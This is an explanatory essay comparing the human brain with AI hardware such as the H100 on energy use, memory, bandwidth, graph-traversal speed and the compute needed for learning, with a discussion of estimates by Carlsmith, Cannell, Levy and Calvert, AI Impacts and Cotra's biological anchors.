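Words are hard to treat as equal units of work, because a sentence of small talk and the last line of a proof may have the same length. A better comparison uses a task that both the AI and the person can complete to the same standard, and counts all the energy used from the request to the finished result, including failed attempts. An hour of a person's work then counts as 20 watt-hours in the brain, regardless of how many words it produces.

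### Where to draw the system boundary

The figure for human power use can cover the cortex, the whole brain, the body or the food supply. Lennie's figure for the cortex's ATP production implies that the cortex uses about 9 watts, if each molecule of glucose yields 30 molecules of ATP. The whole brain uses 20 watts and the whole body about 100 watts. The American food system consumes roughly 500 gigawatts, or 1,500 watts for each of 330 million people, not counting the sunlight that falls on crops.

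The machine's boundary can widen in the same way, from the chip to the server, then the data centre, then the factory. NVIDIA's server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1,300 watts per chip. If cooling and power losses add a fifth, the total is about 1,500 watts per chip.

| | Human | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest on both sides | 9 W (cortex) | 700 W (chip) | 78 |
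| Usual comparison | 20 W (brain) | 700 W (chip) | 35 |
| With supporting systems | 100 W (body) | 1,500 W (data centre) | 15 |
| With food supply | 1,500 W | 1,500 W (data centre) | 1 |
| Mismatched | 1,500 W (food supply) | 700 W (chip) | 0.5 |

The last row favours the machine, while comparing the brain's 20 watts with the whole data centre favours the brain. Even with matched boundaries, the ratios range from 1 to 78, so the choice of comparison has to depend on the question. A chip designer would measure the chip, while someone planning a country's energy supply would include the farms and power stations.

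Manufacturing takes a fixed amount of energy, so its share of the total depends on how much the chip is used. If making a chip and its part of the server took 2,000 kilowatt-hours (an invented figure), that would add an average of 46 watts over five years of constant work, but 460 watts during working hours if the chip were busy only a tenth of the time. The human equivalent is the energy used in upbringing and education.

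In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google reports that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. Counting only the active AI chips, as many earlier estimates did, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The rest went to ordinary processors and memory, machines kept idle in case demand rose, and cooling. The choice of which data-center equipment to count can therefore change the result by a factor of 2.4. The larger figure equals 864 joules, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. Because it is a median, it is a poor guide to the energy used by the most demanding prompts, such as long reasoning tasks.

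Boundaries matter most in comparisons of carbon emissions. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI system emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person in producing a page of text. It assumes that a person writes 300 words an hour, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. It then assigns the writer 50 minutes of an average resident's total emissions. For an American, at about 15 tonnes a year, that is 1.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

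The weakness is that those emissions include the writer's heating, driving and holidays. Critics argue that these emissions would continue whoever wrote the page. A decision about whether to use AI should count only the emissions it would change.

On that view, the brain accounts for very little energy. Hard thinking raises its power by only 5%, or 1 watt, so 50 minutes of writing adds 0.8 watt-hours. The writer's laptop, at 30 watts, uses 25 watt-hours in that time, as much as a hundred median Gemini prompts. But a person who uses AI also uses a laptop. If they spend ten minutes writing four prompts and checking the results, the total is about 6 watt-hours, so AI cuts energy use by a factor of four rather than hundreds. If nobody would otherwise have written the page, the 6 watt-hours are extra.

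I expect most people who quote the larger ratios have a decision of this kind in mind, but the ratios don't settle it.

### Energy estimated from operation counts

Engineers also try to save energy by imitating how the brain signals. In a spiking neural network, artificial neurons send all-or-nothing spikes and do nothing between them. As with synaptic operations, each spike requires an addition instead of a multiply-and-add, and a connection that receives no spike requires no arithmetic.

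Papers on these networks usually estimate the energy saved instead of measuring it. They count operations and multiply by standard energy figures for an older generation of chips, 4.6 pJ for a multiply-and-add and 0.9 pJ for an addition. *SpikeLogBERT* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a network that sorts the messages in computer logs. That network needs 0.91 billion additions, or 0.82 millijoules, while an ordinary network called LogPPT needs 11.17 billion multiply-and-adds, or 51.38 millijoules. The paper therefore claims a 62.6-fold saving.

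Replacing multiply-and-adds with additions accounts for only a factor of 5.1 in that result. The other factor of 12.3 comes from doing fewer operations than LogPPT, a larger model that is less accurate on this task. Against NuLog, a smaller ordinary network with 99.8% accuracy, the claimed saving is 8.2-fold. Bui and colleagues ran nothing on a spiking chip and leave that to future work.

The same two costs show when spikes save energy. In an ordinary network, each connection costs 4.6 pJ per inference. In a spiking network it costs 0.9 pJ for every spike that arrives. With s spikes per connection, the costs are equal when

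0.9 × s = 4.6, so s = 5.1

A spiking network therefore uses less energy than an equivalent non-spiking network if each synapse receives fewer than about five spikes per inference. A network that runs for 16 time steps, as SpikeLogBERT does, stays below this limit if its neurons fire in less than a third of those steps.

This break-even leaves out memory. A chip has to fetch the parameter and the neuron's current state before it can add them, and then store the result. Barba Roque and Cruz (2025), in *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables*, cite an estimate of three loads and one store for a multiply-and-add, and two loads and one store for an addition. Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026), in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs*, give these steps a cost. If an addition costs 1 unit, they assume that a multiplication costs 4 and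 a memory access 5:

- multiply-and-add: 4 + 1 + (4 × 5) = 25 units
- addition: 1 + (3 × 5) = 16 units

The break-even point falls from 5.1 spikes to 25/16, or about 1.6. If memory access used so much more energy than arithmetic that the arithmetic became negligible, the break-even point would fall to 4/3.

Spiking neurons also update their voltage at every time step, whether or not a spike arrives. In the same model, each update uses 39.6 units, while an ordinary neuron uses 27 units once. For a neuron with 32 inputs over ten steps, the updates add about 12 units per connection, and the break-even point drops to 0.84 spikes. With 1,000 inputs, the updates add little per connection, so the break-even point stays near 1.5 spikes.

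Networks of equal size may not be equally capable, so Kranzlmüller and colleagues also divide energy by a measure of how finely a network can sort its inputs into regions. They find that spiking networks use less energy relative to this measure than ordinary networks do, if they are wide and inactive enough. But the measure is a theoretical maximum, and when they tested small random networks, the number of regions grew much faster with width in ordinary networks than in spiking ones. The correction may therefore make spiking networks look more efficient than they are.

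*NAVIR* (Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare an energy estimate with results from hardware. It describes a system that combines lip-reading with sound to recognise speech in noisy factories, run on a commercial spiking chip attached to a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Operation counts predicted that the lip-reading network would use 13 times less energy than its ordinary equivalent. On the board, the chip used 4.9 times less energy than the Pi's own processor running the same spiking network.

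The two ratios have different baselines, so the measurement doesn't directly test the prediction. In absolute terms, the estimate from operation counts was 0.31 millijoules for a whole sentence, but a single inference on the board took about 59 millijoules, roughly 190 times as much. That measured figure excludes the energy the Pi uses while idle. Including idle power reduces the chip's advantage over the processor from 4.9 times to 1.6 times.

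The spiking chip lost its advantage on the full model with sound and video. The software that fits the network onto the chip split one part into nine passes instead of one, and the chip slowed to a fifth of the processor's speed. The two used almost the same energy per inference excluding idle power, but the spiking chip used about three times as much when idle power was included.

Barba Roque and Cruz reviewed 13 energy metrics for spiking networks and rated operation counts as easy to obtain but a poor guide to real consumption. A developer can still use operation counts to see whether a change to a model is likely to make it more or less efficient on the same hardware, but they can't support a claim that one kind of machine is 60 times as efficient as another.

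### How close is the brain to the physical limit?

Carlsmith used the minimum energy for erasing a bit to limit the brain's operations. Others have used it to ask how much better than a brain a machine could become. Erasing a bit leaves a 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings have to gain what the memory loses, in the form of heat. Landauer's limit is the smallest amount of heat that will do:

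E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the limit is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

In his dialogue on biological anchors, Yudkowsky claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than this limit allows. He attributed this to the thousands of ions that a neuron pumps across each stretch of membrane to prepare for another spike. He contrasted neurons with the enzyme that makes ATP, which may be close to 100% efficient but has had well over a billion years to evolve.

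His number implies a rate of bit erasures in the brain. Dividing Carlsmith's ceiling of about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second by half a million gives roughly 1.3 × 10^16, which is the rate if the brain does 10^15 operations a second and each erases 13 bits. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on the estimate of operations. At 10^13 operations a second, the brain would be 50 million times above the limit, and at 10^17 it would be about 5,000 times above it.

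Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about neuroscience and AI, called Yudkowsky "completely out of his depth" in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He had set out the opposing case in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), where he argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. He gave three reasons:

- Reliable bits cost more than the minimum. At Landauer's limit, by his account, a switch is wrong almost half the time, and making errors rare takes about 50 times as much energy.
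- A synapse multiplies by analogue means, letting through a number of charged particles that represents the result. Eight-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them. For all the brain's synapses, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
- Wires lose energy along their whole length. He treated a wire as a row of tiles a nanometre long, each passing on the bit at the cost of one reliable bit. For the brain's wiring, this gives about 1 watt.

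Cannell puts the brain's power at about 10 watts, so a minimum of 1 or 2 leaves little room for improvement.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) answers each point. Storing a bit reliably does take more energy, but a machine can in principle recover most of it when it erases the bit. Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue, and the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue one. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

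In the discussion that followed, Cannell said that he meant the limits of conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit. He agreed that he should say so more consistently. He doubts that reversible computers, which would recover that energy, will be practical for a long time.

Even conventional equipment casts doubt on the claim about wires. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a contest in which Cannell offered prize money for criticism. One entry used the specifications of a 100-metre coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits a second. It therefore loses less than 0.06 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's minimum of about 10.

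Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety and one of the four winners, argued that the tile model is wrong for short wires on a chip. When the voltage at one end rises, it rises along the whole wire together, so there is no chain of separate bits to erase and copy. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, ended up "much more skeptical" of them.

According to the entry, real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre because of many engineering constraints. The cable shows that these constraints, not thermodynamics, set the figure, so better engineering could in principle lower it. That doesn't mean anyone can build chip wiring as efficient as the cable.

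Specialists Open Philanthropy consulted also disagreed. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain's computation is close to Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert argues that an organ that uses so much energy has probably evolved to be highly efficient. He adds that physicists in his field regard reversible computing as a non-starter.

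Riedel and Wolpert could both be right, because evolution can refine a design thoroughly without bringing it near the limit for all possible designs. Yudkowsky's figure is plausible as an estimate of the brain's distance from Landauer's limit. Cannell's claim concerns what engineers can achieve with conventional hardware, and his derivation of it from physics has not held up well. The best evidence for his claim is that chips have only now reached the brain's range of energy per operation, after decades of improvement. If chips eventually use a hundredth of that energy per operation, he will have been wrong about the practical limit as well.

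### Does energy constrain AI?

Cannell thinks the answer affects how fast AI could improve. If hardware can become a million times more efficient than a brain, progress could continue for a long time after machines match people. If it can't, matching people will use up most of the available improvement. Commenters on his 2023 essay asked why efficiency should matter so much, when a brain has to fit inside a skull but a developer can build a computer the size of a factory.

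Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that power supply limits superintelligence. They think a superintelligence would have to outperform a large population rather than one person, on hardware far less efficient than brains, and would probably need more energy than a highly industrialised country has. A simplified version of the calculation multiplies the brain's 20 watts by the number of brains to outperform and by the ratio of the hardware's power use to a brain's. For a million brains and a ratio of 10,000, the result is 200 gigawatts. With the H100's ratio of 35, it is 0.7 gigawatts, which one large power station can supply.

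The result therefore depends on the inefficiency, which we can't determine from a brain. Sandberg (2016) explains why in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. A machine that copies the brain's firing has to spend energy on billions of spikes, but one with its own design might work directly with the ideas those spikes represent, as a pocket calculator already does for arithmetic. Sandberg concludes that we can't infer much about the energy AI will need from the energy needed to emulate a brain.

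Byrnes argued that even if a machine used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. American industrial customers now pay roughly 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Power relative to a brain | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 35 times (one H100) | 700 W | $0.06 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $1.80 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $18 |

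At that price, his claim is no longer quite true. Electricity for a machine using about 4,000 times the brain's power would cost as much as the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Where the minimum is $15, the equivalent figure is about 8,300 times. But the argument still holds at a factor of 1,000, which Byrnes has also used, because the electricity would then cost much less than either wage. A machine that did skilled work could also cost far more than the minimum wage and still be worth running.

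A comment on *Brain Efficiency*, apparently by Cannell, reaches a similar conclusion. By his figures, a 1-kilowatt AI worker would be 100 times less efficient than a brain and 10 times less efficient than a body, but this would hardly matter because wages are so much higher than the cost of the energy a person uses.

Chips would cost more than their electricity. A machine drawing 200 kilowatts would contain about 286 H100s. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $570 an hour. The electricity would cost $18 an hour, which would matter little to a buyer who could afford the chips.

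Current electricity prices are a poor guide at very large scale, however, because buying that much electricity would change its price. The world generates less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough to run at most 25 million machines that draw 200 kilowatts each, or about 7 billion that draw 700 watts each. Many countries have more than 25 million workers, so energy would severely limit AI if each machine continued to need 200 kilowatts.

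Energy is a much tighter constraint for a machine that has to carry its own supply. A battery holding 1 kilowatt-hour would run a brain for 50 hours, an H100 for 86 minutes, and a 200-kilowatt machine for 18 seconds.

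## Measure memory and communication

Memory and communication often limit large AI systems, while electricity seldom does. An H100 serving a single user spends nearly all its time reading parameters from memory. If moving information limits brains too, counting operations misses the harder part of the work in both.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) argues for measuring communication. Larger computers need more connections per processor. The brain is large, and it spends much of its mass and energy on axons, the long fibres that carry spikes. AI Impacts infers that communication is very valuable to the brain, since evolution would otherwise have put those resources to another use.

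The large share of the brain's resources that goes to communication shows only that communication is worth those resources, not that it is the bottleneck. Evolution could have balanced the brain's use of resources so well that giving slightly more to communication would help no more than giving the same amount to anything else.

AI Impacts' argument about hardware has held up better. AI Impacts expected special-purpose chips to speed up arithmetic more than communication. The H100's listed speed is 29 times higher for 16-bit arithmetic on its special circuits than for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, but the same bandwidth carries only four times as many 16-bit numbers as 64-bit numbers.

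### What communication costs the cortex

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, tried to separate the energy used for communication from the energy used for computation. *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a commentary on their work, explains that communication carries information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain. Computation turns an input into a different output. In Levy and Calvert's account, a neuron computes when it uses incoming spikes to estimate or predict something, and it encodes the answer in the intervals between its own spikes.

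The ratio covers only the cortex, so it doesn't mean that communication uses 35/36 of the brain's 20 watts. It is also sensitive to the details of the calculation. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, a 2020 preprint by the same authors, estimates that communication takes just over 20 times as much energy as computation.

The ratio of communication energy to computation energy depends heavily on where the line between them is drawn. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) used a narrower definition of computation and attributed 99.998% of the energy to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to 1. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*, estimated that in rodents 47% of the energy goes to spikes and 34% to their effects in the receiving cell. Counting the spikes as communication and their effects as computation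 gives a ratio of only 1.4 to 1.

Counting both uses of energy, Levy and Calvert calculated that a cortical neuron gets the most information per joule when about 2,000 of its inputs transmit successfully, which is close to the number they derive from anatomical and physiological data. This supports their general approach to dividing the energy, but other ratios might fit the data too.

The ratio of the energy a chip spends reading parameters to the energy it spends on arithmetic depends on how many people are using it. For one user of a 10-billion-parameter model, the H100's ratio is 300. When batching lets nine users share each reading, the ratio falls to about 33, close to Levy and Calvert's figure for the cortex. But the chip spends most of its energy fetching parameters, while a brain keeps its synapses in place and sends spikes to them.

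### Traversed edges per second

In the TEPS benchmark, a computer builds a large random graph, picks 64 starting points, and searches outwards from each one. It visits the starting point's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of links, or edges, it follows per second. The search needs little arithmetic, but each link can lead anywhere in memory or to another processor, so most of the time goes to fetching data.

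AI Impacts estimated the brain's score by treating each synapse as an edge and each arriving spike as one traversal. Grace gives the inputs as 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second:

- low: 1.8 × 10^14 × 0.1 = 0.18 × 10^14 TEPS
- high: 3.2 × 10^14 × 2 = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

AI Impacts presents this measure as a relatively independent check on estimates of the brain's computation. But its figure for the brain, synapses multiplied by firing rate, is also the simplest estimate of the brain's operations, counting one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. The two comparisons therefore differ only in how they measure the computer, and an error in the firing rate affects both in the same way.

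The estimate also rests on several assumptions, which AI Impacts sets out:

- Communication inside a neuron doesn't count. If it matters, the estimate is too low.
- A spike carries about as much information as one traversal. The timing of a spike could add more, but doubling the precision of the timing adds only one bit. One of the authors expected the error to be less than a factor of two.
- Synapses receive spikes at the average rate at which neurons fire. If fast-firing neurons have more synapses than slow ones, the true figure is higher.
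- The two graphs are similar enough to compare. The largest benchmark graph in 2014 had about 2 × 10^12 points with 32 links each, whereas the brain has 10^11 neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 links each.

The last assumption may matter less than it seems to, because search time depends mainly on the number of edges. The layout of the edges could matter more. A random graph is a hard case because its links run between all parts of the graph, while many of a brain's connections may be short and local. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a platform for simulating a brain on GPUs, found that dividing the neurons carefully among the chips made the simulation more efficient. A computer that imitated a brain might therefore need a lower score than AI Impacts' figure suggests.

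A computer can follow the links of any graph that fits in its memory, but a brain can follow only its own. So the estimate is of how fast a computer would have to follow links to simulate a brain's connections and spikes, not of how a brain would do on the benchmark.

### From edges to operations

AI Impacts converted its TEPS estimate into FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in supercomputers, about 1.9 billion TEPS per teraFLOPS. Dividing 0.18 × 10^14 by 1.9 × 10^9 gives about 9,500 teraFLOPS, or 10^16 FLOP/s, and the upper TEPS estimate gives 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The conversion assigns 526 FLOP to each spike at each synapse, more than five times Carlsmith's upper figure for processing a spike. That number comes from how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in the supercomputers of the time, not from evidence about neurons.

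The conversion from TEPS to FLOP/s depends heavily on the numerical precision at which a chip's speed is measured. In late 2025 NVIDIA announced a record of 410 trillion TEPS on 8,192 H100s, or 50 GTEPS per chip. At the chip's 64-bit speed of 34 teraFLOPS, that is 1.5 GTEPS per teraFLOPS, not far from the old ratio. At its 16-bit speed of 989 teraFLOPS, the ratio is 0.05, and the same estimate for the brain becomes 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP/s. The estimate rises about 40-fold because the chip rounds its numbers more coarsely, though nothing about the brain has changed.

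The prices in AI Impacts' estimate are out of date. In 2015 the best machine, Sequoia, reached 23 trillion TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range, and a GTEPS cost $0.26 an hour. The new record is well inside the range. At a rental price of $2 an hour per H100, a GTEPS costs about $0.04 an hour, so the brain's range would cost $720 to $26,000 an hour instead of $4,700 to $170,000. The price fell by a factor of six to seven in a decade, whereas Grace had guessed it would fall tenfold every four years. The comparison is rough because it relies on one record run and one rental price, but the shortfall is too large for that to explain easily.

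Graph500, which ranks computers by TEPS, still publishes new lists, but the benchmark poorly reflects how AI hardware is used. A language model's parameters are stored in long blocks, which the chip reads in a predetermined order. Chips running a large model together also exchange intermediate results on a fixed schedule. TEPS measures performance on tasks where each step determines where the next piece of data is. It remains relevant to simulating a brain spike by spike, but memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips are more useful for sizing a computer for a language model.

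### How much a brain could store

The usual estimate of the brain's memory multiplies the number of synapses by the information in each one. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues estimated the information per synapse by looking for places where one axon touches the same dendrite twice. Both synapses have received the same spikes on the same cell, so they have the same history. If the brain sets synapse strength precisely, they should be the same size.

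Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found 17 such pairs in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, of three rats. Within a pair, the sizes typically varied by only 8.3% of their mean. Across all the synapses, the largest was about 60 times the size of the smallest. The researchers calculated how many steps fit into that range if an observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time:

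log(60) ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

A synapse with 26 possible sizes can store log2(26) = 4.7 bits. The number of bits is easy to confuse with the number of states. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites this study for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", but 4.7 states would store only 2.2 bits, which would halve the total.

If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes. That is about 740 to 7,400 times the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

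The estimate extrapolates from a few pairs of synapses in one part of a rat's brain to the whole human brain. It could be too low, because measurement errors make the synapses in a pair look less alike than they are. It could also be too high, because a synapse with 26 possible sizes stores 4.7 bits only if all sizes are equally common. Multiplying by the number of synapses also assumes that each varies independently, which is false for the matching pairs, since a synapse that matches its neighbour stores almost nothing new. Such pairs are a small minority, but other synapses may store overlapping information in less obvious ways.

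The wiring between neurons could also hold information. *Cellular computation and cognition* points out that a full table showing whether each of 10^10 cortical neurons connects to each of the others would have 10^20 entries, or 10^20 bits, which is over 20,000 times the largest estimate from synapse strength. But an adult brain probably can't make most of those connections. If each neuron could make or break connections with only ten others, the wiring would add 10^11 bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which is negligible compared with 59 terabytes.

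### Are the stored bits useful?

Stored information is useful only if the rest of the brain can retrieve it. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes what an ideal observer could read from a synapse from what a network can store and safely retrieve through its own spikes. An electron microscope is close to an ideal observer, but a neuron is not, because synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives.

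Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it takes to average out these failures and reach the precision they observed. A synapse that releases half the time needs 145 spikes, or 2.4 minutes at one spike per second, and one that releases a tenth of the time needs 1,306 spikes, or nearly 22 minutes. They conclude that a single spike can't read out the stored value. The brain may get around this by combining many synapses at once, but those synapses would then represent only one number. With ten synapses per number, only a tenth of the 59 to 590 terabytes would be distinct information.

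Chips also waste memory. Olin-Ammentorp notes that developers can now reduce parameters to as few as 4 bits. If a model works about as well at 4 bits as it did at 16, three-quarters of its original memory added little to its performance. The 59 terabytes and 80 gigabytes are therefore both capacities, and neither measures how much knowledge a brain or a model contains.

### Is a synapse a parameter?

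A synapse and a parameter both set how strongly one unit affects another, and learning changes both. At 4.7 bits, a synapse is about as precise as a 4-bit parameter. Given these similarities, one could count each synapse as one parameter. By that count, the largest language models, which have a trillion parameters or more, are up to 100 to 1,000 times smaller than a human brain.

A synapse may count as more than one parameter, because the 4.7 bits describe only its size. Olin-Ammentorp lists other properties that vary, including the chance that the synapse releases neurotransmitter and the local chemistry. A parameter is one fixed number, so a network would need additional numbers to imitate a synapse whose effect changes within a second.

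But one parameter can do the job of many synapses, because a network can reuse it. A language model applies the same parameters to every token, and many image-recognition networks use the same small set to detect edges at every position in a picture. A brain can't move a synapse around the visual field, so it needs separate synapses for each position. To detect edges at 10,000 positions with 25 inputs each, the brain would need 250,000 synapses, but the network needs only 25 parameters. I think reuse is the larger effect for vision, though nobody can use it to calculate how many synapses a parameter replaces across the whole brain.

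Parameters and synapses also need different amounts of storage. In an ordinary artificial network, a parameter's position in the stored list determines which units it connects. A computer that copied a brain's irregular wiring might have to record the destination of each synapse, and identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits. Without compression, these addresses would take up eight times as much memory as the synapse strengths.

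The number of synapses is a weak guide to how large a model must be to do human-level work. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up 1 terabyte of memory and fits on 13 H100s. Whether that is enough for human-level work depends on what the model can do.

### Bandwidth

The figures for memory and activity can be combined into a bandwidth. The result is a rough calculation made for this comparison, not a published estimate. Suppose a computer imitates a brain and has to fetch a synapse's strength each time a spike arrives there. At Olin-Ammentorp's mean rate of 0.7 spikes a second, the traffic is

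10^14 × 0.7 × 4.7 ÷ 8 = 4.1 × 10^13 bytes per second

or 41 terabytes a second, and 410 with 10^15 synapses. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so matching this takes 12 to 120 chips. A Rubin GPU reads 19.2, so it takes between 2 and 21.

A brain has no such traffic, so the calculation describes only what a conventional chip would need. It also assumes that the computer fetches only the synaptic strengths it needs. If the computer instead read every synapse once a millisecond, it would need 59,000 terabytes a second even with 10^14 synapses.

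The table shows how many H100s would equal one brain on each measure.

| | Brain | One H100 | H100s per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^15 FLOP/s (estimate) | 10^15 FLOP/s (16-bit peak) | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 41 to 410 TB/s (if a computer fetched each strength) | 3.35 TB/s | 12 to 120 |
| Memory | 59 to 590 TB | 80 GB | 740 to 7,400 |
| Edges followed | 18 to 640 trillion TEPS | 50 billion TEPS (share of the record run) | 360 to 13,000 |

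On these estimates, arithmetic is easier to supply than memory capacity. A developer who bought 740 H100s to hold a brain-sized model would also have the arithmetic capacity of 740 brains. Memory bandwidth would be sufficient for many purposes too. Each chip can read its full 80 gigabytes in 24 milliseconds, and all the chips can read at once, so the model could take about 40 steps a second. If each step produced a token, the model would generate text several times faster than people speak, although delays between the chips would slow it down.

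Most of the arithmetic capacity would sit idle unless many users shared the model. The site of 40,000 Rubin GPUs has enough arithmetic capacity to run 160,000 minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Its 11,520 terabytes of memory, however, can hold only 20 to 195 different brain-sized models. The site could still serve 160,000 people at the assumed speed, but they would be talking to copies of at most 195 minds. If each mind had to keep learning separately, as people do, memory would limit how many minds the site could run.

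### What comes out

This internal activity produces surprisingly few bits of output. Olin-Ammentorp cites Zheng and Meister's estimate that people speak, play video games and solve Rubik's cubes at on the order of 10 bits per second.

A fast typist presses about ten keys a second. A free choice among 26 letters would carry 4.7 bits, but a reader can often guess the next letter in English text, so each one adds only about 1 bit. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits, and a person who memorised a scrambled cube in six seconds would take in 11 bits a second.

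Rates inside the brain are far higher. Levy and Calvert calculated in a preprint that a single cortical neuron can briefly handle more than 7 bits a second, nearly as much as the whole person puts out. For 16 billion neurons, that would be about 10^11 bits a second, though overlap between the neurons' messages would lower the true total.

One objection to the figure of 10 bits is that it counts only what the task records. A typist also keeps her balance, controls each finger's path and adjusts her grip on a cup of coffee, and none of this appears in the text. A dancer's or a surgeon's movements might carry much more information, depending on how finely an observer measured them. The figure is best read as the rate at which people make the choices that a particular task records.

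Output in bits is a poor measure of capability. An H100 running the 10-billion-parameter model produces about 330 tokens a second for one user. At four letters per token and 1 bit per letter, that is 1,300 bits a second, or 130 times the typist's rate, even though the chip has less than 1/700 of the brain's estimated memory. The typist could also raise her rate to 47 bits a second by hitting letters at random.

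## Add up the cost of learning

An H100 can write faster than any typist because a developer has already trained the model it runs. Comparing only the computation used while writing leaves out that training and the years the typist spent learning to read and write. To compare the computation needed to acquire an ability, we have to add up the total for each. A model's total is its training compute, while a person's could be the computation of one lifetime, of all evolution, or of something in between. By the usual estimates, evolution's total is 10^17 times a lifetime's.

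### One lifetime

Lifetime compute is the number of operations a brain performs from birth to adulthood. If the brain's speed is 10^15 FLOP/s and growing up takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years), the total is

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

The age hardly matters, since stopping at 16 would only halve the result. The uncertainty in the brain's speed matters much more.

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Later models may have used more, but developers seldom publish the figure. The table compares Grok 4's training compute with a brain's lifetime compute across Carlsmith's main range of estimates.

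| Brain's speed | Lifetime compute | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 50,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 500 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 5 |

Developers have therefore passed one human lifetime of computation unless the brain performs more than 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Cotra's six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods. Cotra didn't know which biological quantity was the best guide, so she based estimates on six and gave each a probability. These probabilities add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that training needs more computation than any of the six estimates.

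| Anchor | Central figure (FLOP) | Main assumption | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24, adjusted to 10^28 | Machines learn about as efficiently as a child, after a correction | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | A brain-sized model can learn from examples about 32 seconds long | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | The model needs only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
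| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | Each example lasts about 9 hours | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | Each example lasts about a year | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | Machine training is about as efficient as natural selection | 10% |

**The lifetime anchor** starts at 10^24, but Cotra multiplied it by about 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". She did this partly because existing models needed far more experience than people do, and partly because babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a model has to learn. She then ruled out amounts of computation that developers had already used, and assigned lower probability to amounts slightly above those. This raised the central figure from 10^27 to 10^28.

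**The neural-network anchors** multiply three quantities:

training FLOP = model's FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra assumed a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain, and has 3 × 10^14 parameters. She estimated the number of examples from how data requirements grew with model size in existing networks. The length of an example is the "effective horizon", which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. *Biological Anchors* contrasts playing a slot machine, where the result is known in a second, with starting a company, where the result might take ten years.

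At 32 seconds per example, the model performs 3.2 × 10^17 operations on each, so 10^31 operations are enough for about 3 × 10^13 examples. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The horizon accounts for most of the ten-million-fold gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon figures.

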